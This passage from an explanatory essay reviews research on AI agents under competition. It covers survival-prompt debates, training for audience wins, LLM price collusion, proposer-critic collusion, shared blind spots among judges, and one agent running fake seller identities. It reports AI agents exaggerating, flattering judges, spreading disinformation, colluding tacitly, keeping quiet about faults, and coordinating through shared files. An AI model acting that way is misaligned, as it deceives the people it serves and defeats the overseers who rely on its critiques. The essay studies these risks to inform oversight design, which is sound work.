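- incendiary tone, or provoking fear, anger or urgency
- aggressiveness, or belittling opponents instead of answering them
- sycophancy, or flattering the judge or other agents

The table gives the results for four agents. Factuality is the average rating, from 0 to 1, that a model gave an answer's claims after checking them against web searches.

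| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With the survival prompt | With the prompt and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasion: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasion: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

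The survival prompt made the answers worse on all three tasks, though only slightly on the searches. Most of the extra competitive behaviour was puffery, followed by incendiary tone and aggressiveness. In the persuasion task, the share of cases in which an agent's answers drifted off topic rose from 14.7 to 80.7 per cent, but on the research questions it fell from 25.4 to 17.5 per cent.

The ten-agent groups behaved in much the same way. With the survival prompt, their over-competition score on persuasion was 0.92 and their factuality score was 0.36. Ma and colleagues don't report a ten-agent debate without the prompt, so it isn't clear how much the prompt changed these groups' behavior.

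#### Fair, biased and peer judges

After every round, the fair judge scored each answer on criteria such as correctness and clarity and suggested improvements. This reduced over-competition on every task and made the essays and research answers more factual. But accuracy on the searches fell from 0.20 to 0.10, which an overseer who measured only the agents' behaviour would have missed. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents' answers converge and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires.

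The biased judge praised some agents and criticised others regardless of what they wrote. The agents became less aggressive and less incendiary but much more sycophantic, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 and o3 also exaggerated slightly more. This resembles the influence activity of managers who seek favour with headquarters, since flattery may seem worth trying when better work won't change the verdict.

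In another version, the agents themselves voted for the worst answer in each round, which also reduced over-competition in their answers. But as the eliminations went on, their explanations of their votes became more aggressive, and they criticised opponents more often to protect themselves. The votes still roughly matched the models' public ranking, so the agents' peer reviews seem to have been more useful than the students'.

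#### Was it the rivalry or the threat?

All the pressure in these debates came from a prompt. The agents had no experience of being removed, and may have been acting out the kind of contest the prompt described. The scores for incendiary language are also uncertain, because the model that assigned them may have flagged essays that were merely forceful. The factuality scores are better evidence of harm, although a model assigned those too.

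The agents' own explanations don't settle whether competition made them behave worse, because the explanations changed with the result the agents were given. Ma and colleagues asked each agent why it had competed so hard, after telling it in one case that it had won and in another that it had lost, whatever the real result. o3 blamed the rules 7 per cent of the time when told it had won and 86 per cent when told it had lost. Claude Opus 4 showed the opposite pattern, at 42 per cent when told it had won and 2 per cent when told it had lost.

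The prompt combined a threat with a contest, and other experiments suggest that either alone can make agents behave worse. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a model managing a company's finances had no rivals but faced dismissal if the company kept losing money. Models in this position sometimes took risky actions to avoid it.

*neuralFOMO* (2025) tested rivalry without a threat. In one of its games, a model could take 5 points and give its peer 7, or take 4 and give its peer 1. The second choice earns the model one point less but puts it ahead. Only some of the eight models showed this kind of envy, so an overseer can't assume that a model will sabotage its rivals whenever doing so would improve its rank.

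In *MemeEconomy* (2026), Mistral Large's score for openly acknowledging the harm in its decisions fell from 54.6 per cent in normal conditions to 31.3 per cent under financial pressure and 18.3 per cent in a tournament against rivals. Yet Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4, which behaved safely, won the tournament. Bad behaviour under competition may therefore bring no advantage, in which case selecting the winners would not spread it.

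Some systems remove the losers. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six simulated agents contribute resources to shared projects, and every ten turns the system eliminates the one that has contributed least. An agent can therefore protect itself by reducing a rival's contribution as well as by increasing its own. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) removes agents only when they go bankrupt, and replaces them with altered copies of the most profitable ones. Agents therefore have less reason to harm each other, but selection can still change traits that nobody meant to select if those traits happen to accompany profitable ones.

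### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Training can turn a temporary response to competition into a lasting habit. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models competed for an outside audience rather than for an overseer's approval, but the training was much like training to win a judge's vote.

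For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 people with different backgrounds, chose between them, and training reinforced the majority's choice. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each person thought of the messages. The researchers compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

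The results below are for text feedback. A 50 per cent win rate would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
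| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. Across both training methods, harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou plot, even though they told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, a trained model changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80.

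People seem to share the audience's preference. Human participants who were shown pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent.

Some of the percentages in the paper's abstract make the effect look larger than it was. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, for example, was an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts. For sales, the abstract also pairs the gain from one training method with the increase in misrepresentation from the other. With the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15, and its win rate barely changed, so the added dishonesty is hard to explain as a competitive tactic. The main comparison is with a model that had no further training, so some of the harm may come from further training of any kind and not from the contest.

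Nobody seems to have published a direct replication by December 2026, and the closest experiments have conflicting results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained models to bargain for their own gain, with no special reward for deception. They became better at bargaining and less honest, whether buying or selling. When both sides were trained this way, their bargains left them worse off overall. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training that favoured a company's interests didn't significantly increase deception, and training for honesty reduced it. That experiment covered only a few open-weight models, so it could have missed a modest increase.

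### When does a contest do the most harm?

In both the theory and the experiments with students, larger prizes led to more sabotage. There is less evidence for AI. Ma and colleagues compared a debate with and without a threat, and El and Zou compared models before and after training, but neither study varied the size of the prize. Larger rewards would probably make AI agents behave worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

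There is more evidence that harm grows when quality is hard to check. The over-competition score in the Hunger Game Debate was about six times as high on the research questions and essays as on the searches, which had definite answers. Essays invite heated language anyway, but ordinary debate scored far lower on the same tasks. The simulated customers in El and Zou's experiment saw the sales pitches but not the product descriptions, so they could not catch invented details. The students also distorted their marks for quality more readily than their counts.

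*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) fits this pattern. Two models didn't overstate what they had done on short tasks that an outside check could verify. But they succeeded every time on three of the four kinds of task, so they had little to exaggerate.

Lazear and Rosen's model suggests a way to motivate workers without encouraging sabotage. Workers try as hard to meet a fixed standard as to beat a rival if the employer sets the standard and the prize correctly, and harming a colleague doesn't help anyone meet a fixed standard. An overseer could likewise reward every component that passes a set of hidden tests, instead of only the one that passes the most. But a fixed standard requires a way to measure the quality of each piece of work. Where there is none, a fixed standard can't replace a contest, and false criticisms and inflated claims are also hardest to detect.

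## When do supposed rivals fail to oppose each other?

Too little conflict between agents can harm an overseer, as sabotage can, when a critic lets a faulty program pass. In the date-sorting example, the critic might notice that the program fails on records without dates but keep quiet because it gains by doing so. This is collusion, or cooperation between supposed rivals against the overseer's interests. The critic might also miss the fault because it shares the proposer's misconception about dates. Or the two might not be rivals at all, because the same outside supplier controls both under different names.

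In each case the judge sees a program that nobody has objected to, but the remedies differ. A larger reward for finding faults might break up a deal, but it won't help a critic that can't detect the fault.

### How do supervisors and workers collude?

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a firm with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only how many arrive, while the supervisor checks a sample and reports the faults. If the owner can observe every payment between the supervisor and the worker, she can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. He then gains nothing by lying, so she can base the worker's pay on his reports.

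Hidden favours undo this arrangement. If each reported fault costs the worker 10, the worker can pay the supervisor 4 to leave it out, and both are better off. The owner could outbid the worker by paying the supervisor 12 per reported fault. But the pair would then gain 2 from each one, so they could make faulty parts on purpose and split the money. In Tirole's example, which he calls extreme, the pair always choose the report that earns them the most in total, and the supervisor is useless to the owner.

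The owner does better if she can later observe something related to quality, such as customers' complaints, and link the supervisor's pay to it. She can also keep working relationships short, because people who expect to work together for years can repay each other's favours. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants around. He cites studies of French public bodies, where foremen usually sided with their workers, as evidence that such coalitions exist.

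*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the case where the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring, so the supervisor has no findings to hide.

AI components that are meant to check each other might trade leniency instead. Suppose two models take turns as proposer and critic, and for each reported fault the proposer loses 10 points and the critic gains 4. If each model makes one mistake, each ends up with −6 if both report the other's mistake, but 0 if both keep quiet. In a constant-sum debate, the critic would gain 10 for its report, so the models would gain nothing by both keeping quiet. But this protection fails if the models also have goals outside the debate.

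### Would diverse AI systems collude?

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that an overseer can readily prevent collusion among highly capable systems that only answer questions. Collusion tends to get harder as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles, especially if some act as auditors or competitors. If he is right, people could use such systems even for research on AI safety. Tirole's point about long relationships suggests that the systems should also have little shared history.

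Suppose a plot needs 20 systems to keep quiet, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The plot has a 36 per cent chance of staying secret if the systems choose independently, and a 95 per cent chance if they are copies that all make the same choice.

When Drexler defended this idea in 2022, critics replied that systems much more capable than their overseer would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it. They might not even need to communicate if each could predict the others' actions. Different goals wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Two systems that both want control of a laboratory might prefer to take it from its owners and toss a coin for it, since each would otherwise get nothing. Only exactly opposed goals would rule out such a bargain, and the critics doubt that current training methods can produce them.

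Drexler replies that this objection treats every capable system as an agent with goals of its own. A system could be extremely good at a limited task, such as finding faults in a design, without wanting anything that a conspiracy could provide.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether capable systems will have goals beyond their tasks. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that groups of agents may develop such goals, because organising a group can create shared commitments, including one to keeping the group going. The argument is theoretical, but in July 2026 supposedly isolated agents coordinated through shared files, which shows that nominal separation isn't enough to stop agents working together.

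Some people take the intermediate view that a large, carefully designed group could resist collusion but two very capable debaters probably couldn't. The arithmetic above supports this, since a plot that needs only two independent systems to keep quiet would survive 90 per cent of the time.

### Can agents collude without communicating?

Language models can keep prices high without any agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also an AI. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not otherwise communicate.

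Each product cost 1 to make. If the firms charged *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sold

100 × e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

units. This formula gives the following profits per period:

| Situation | First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Highest joint profit | 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
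| First firm undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

A firm that undercuts a high price gains 7 at once. If its rival then returns permanently to the competitive price, the firm loses 12 in every later period. An agent that expects this retaliation therefore has a reason to keep its price high.

In 42 runs with GPT-4, prices were consistently above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, the firms' combined profit came close to the maximum. When the instructions pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents also tended to respond to a price cut with their own cuts, which faded over several periods.

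Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war caused the high prices by rewinding the runs and replacing an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for firms that use different kinds of pricing agent, so using different models doesn't guarantee competition. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions where winners pay their own bids, which matters for AI systems that use bids to decide which component acts.

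High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Struski and colleagues point out that language-model traders often fail to reach the competitive price even in an ordinary market. The experiment with replaced plans is more convincing because it shows that concern about retaliation affected prices.

Agents can also compete too hard. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market with five firms in which each customer compared three prices. With Gemini 3 Flash, 87 per cent of the firms went bankrupt, many after selling below cost, and with GPT 5.4, 67 per cent did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firms went bankrupt, and prices settled at about 1.9 times the unit cost. Each result comes from only three runs, but an overseer can't predict from the rules alone whether agents will compete.

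Rivals may also exploit a weak judge together without meaning to cooperate. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents, at the shoppers' expense.

### What if the critic makes the same mistakes?

Suppose a proposer gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong. A critic that misses a quarter of these errors leaves 5 undetected. But if the critic shares the proposer's misconception in 16 of the 20 errors and misses all of those, plus a quarter of the other 4, it leaves 17 undetected.

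If the judge approves everything the critic doesn't object to, and the critic never objects to a right answer, 94 per cent of approved answers are right with the first critic but only 82 per cent with the second. The second figure is hardly better than the 80 per cent the proposer achieves without a critic. Adding another independent critic of the first kind would reduce undetected errors from 5 to about 1 per 100 answers, while adding ten copies of the second would still leave at least 16.

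An ordinary test might not reveal the difference, because the second critic could catch three quarters of the errors in a general collection and still miss most of this proposer's errors. An overseer should therefore test a critic on mistakes made by the model it will criticise, particularly if the two share weights, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68 per cent of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is

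(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. On questions with more options, the measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

The researchers then asked nine models to mark answers from other models without seeing the right answers. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 per cent against the smaller Qwen model's 41.

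In a study of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued, using a critic from another company gives less protection than it seems to. The study used older open-weight models and multiple-choice questions, so it can't show how much the errors of current models overlap in debates. It also doesn't show that similarity makes judges lenient, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without changing its abilities.

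Panels of similar judges may be little more accurate than a single judge. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models on whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and the best panel of three beat it by only 0.06 percentage points. By comparison, if three judges were each right 89 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time.

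The five candidate judges for these panels came from only two model families, so every panel had at least two related judges. But the judges also had the reference answers, so some of the remaining errors may have come from answers that were hard to match to the reference, or from mistakes in the automatic scoring. A more varied panel might not have avoided those errors. The result is good evidence that adding similar judges can be a waste, but weaker evidence about panels that have to find the right answer themselves.

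### What if one party controls several rivals?

Votes, auctions and reputations lose their value if one party can take part under several names. A party with seven identities can outvote five honest participants, and an auction has no competition if its three bidders share an owner.

In a second experiment, Karten and colleagues simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. They instructed one dishonest agent to run several sellers and advertise poor cars as good ones. Each seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the agent's sellers fell below 0.3, the agent replaced that seller with a new identity that started at 0.8.

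With three identities, the dishonest agent took less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue. With nine of the 12, it took between 10 and 17 per cent, depending on the model that played the buyers. The buyers therefore avoided many of the bad cars, but they also bought less, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. When the agent had six false identities, instructing the buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller's reputation cut its share of revenue by about 30 per cent. The researchers built the deception into the experiment, so the results do not show how often agents would attempt such an attack.

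Much of the problem comes from the generous starting reputation. Starting newcomers at 0.3 would give the dishonest agent less reason to replace an identity, but would also make it harder for honest newcomers to sell anything. Linking reputations to owners would avoid this trade-off if the overseer could verify who they were. An AI economy that gives each new agent some starting money has a similar weakness if a bankrupt agent's owner can enter another agent.

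An overseer who buys components instead of training them herself may not know where they come from. Three critics sold by different companies could all be versions of the same underlying model, even if nobody intended to deceive her. She would then be paying for three critics that share the same blind spots.

### What does diversity buy, and at what cost?

A different model can be worth using as the critic even if it is less capable. In the example with 20 errors, the critic that shares the proposer's misconception leaves 17 undetected. A weaker critic that misses half of all errors, whatever the proposer believes, leaves only 10. But if it also objects to a tenth of the 80 right answers, it raises 8 false alarms, and a judge who can't recognise them may end up worse off.

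Different training data may do more than a different architecture to make models' errors diverse. Goel and colleagues found that changing the architecture might not be enough. They also found that more capable models tended to make similar mistakes, and that this tendency was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. In a separate experiment, a strong model learned more from a weaker model's answers when the two made different mistakes. Diversity can therefore help in training as well as in judging, though this evidence too is only a correlation.

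The easiest way to make rivals differ may be to give them different information. A critic that is a copy of the proposer, but can run the program on records without dates, may find a fault that neither copy would find by reasoning. Private information could also make tacit collusion harder, because each party would know less about what the other is doing. But the judge needs some way to check the critic's reports, or the critic can invent test results.

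Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that groups of agents with different ways of thinking are more likely to make scientific breakthroughs than a single superintelligent system. But Sunehag points out that a group may need more total work than one system with the same resources, because its members have to coordinate. For an overseer, adding a critic is worth the extra work only if it catches errors that the others miss, so she should measure that before adding one.
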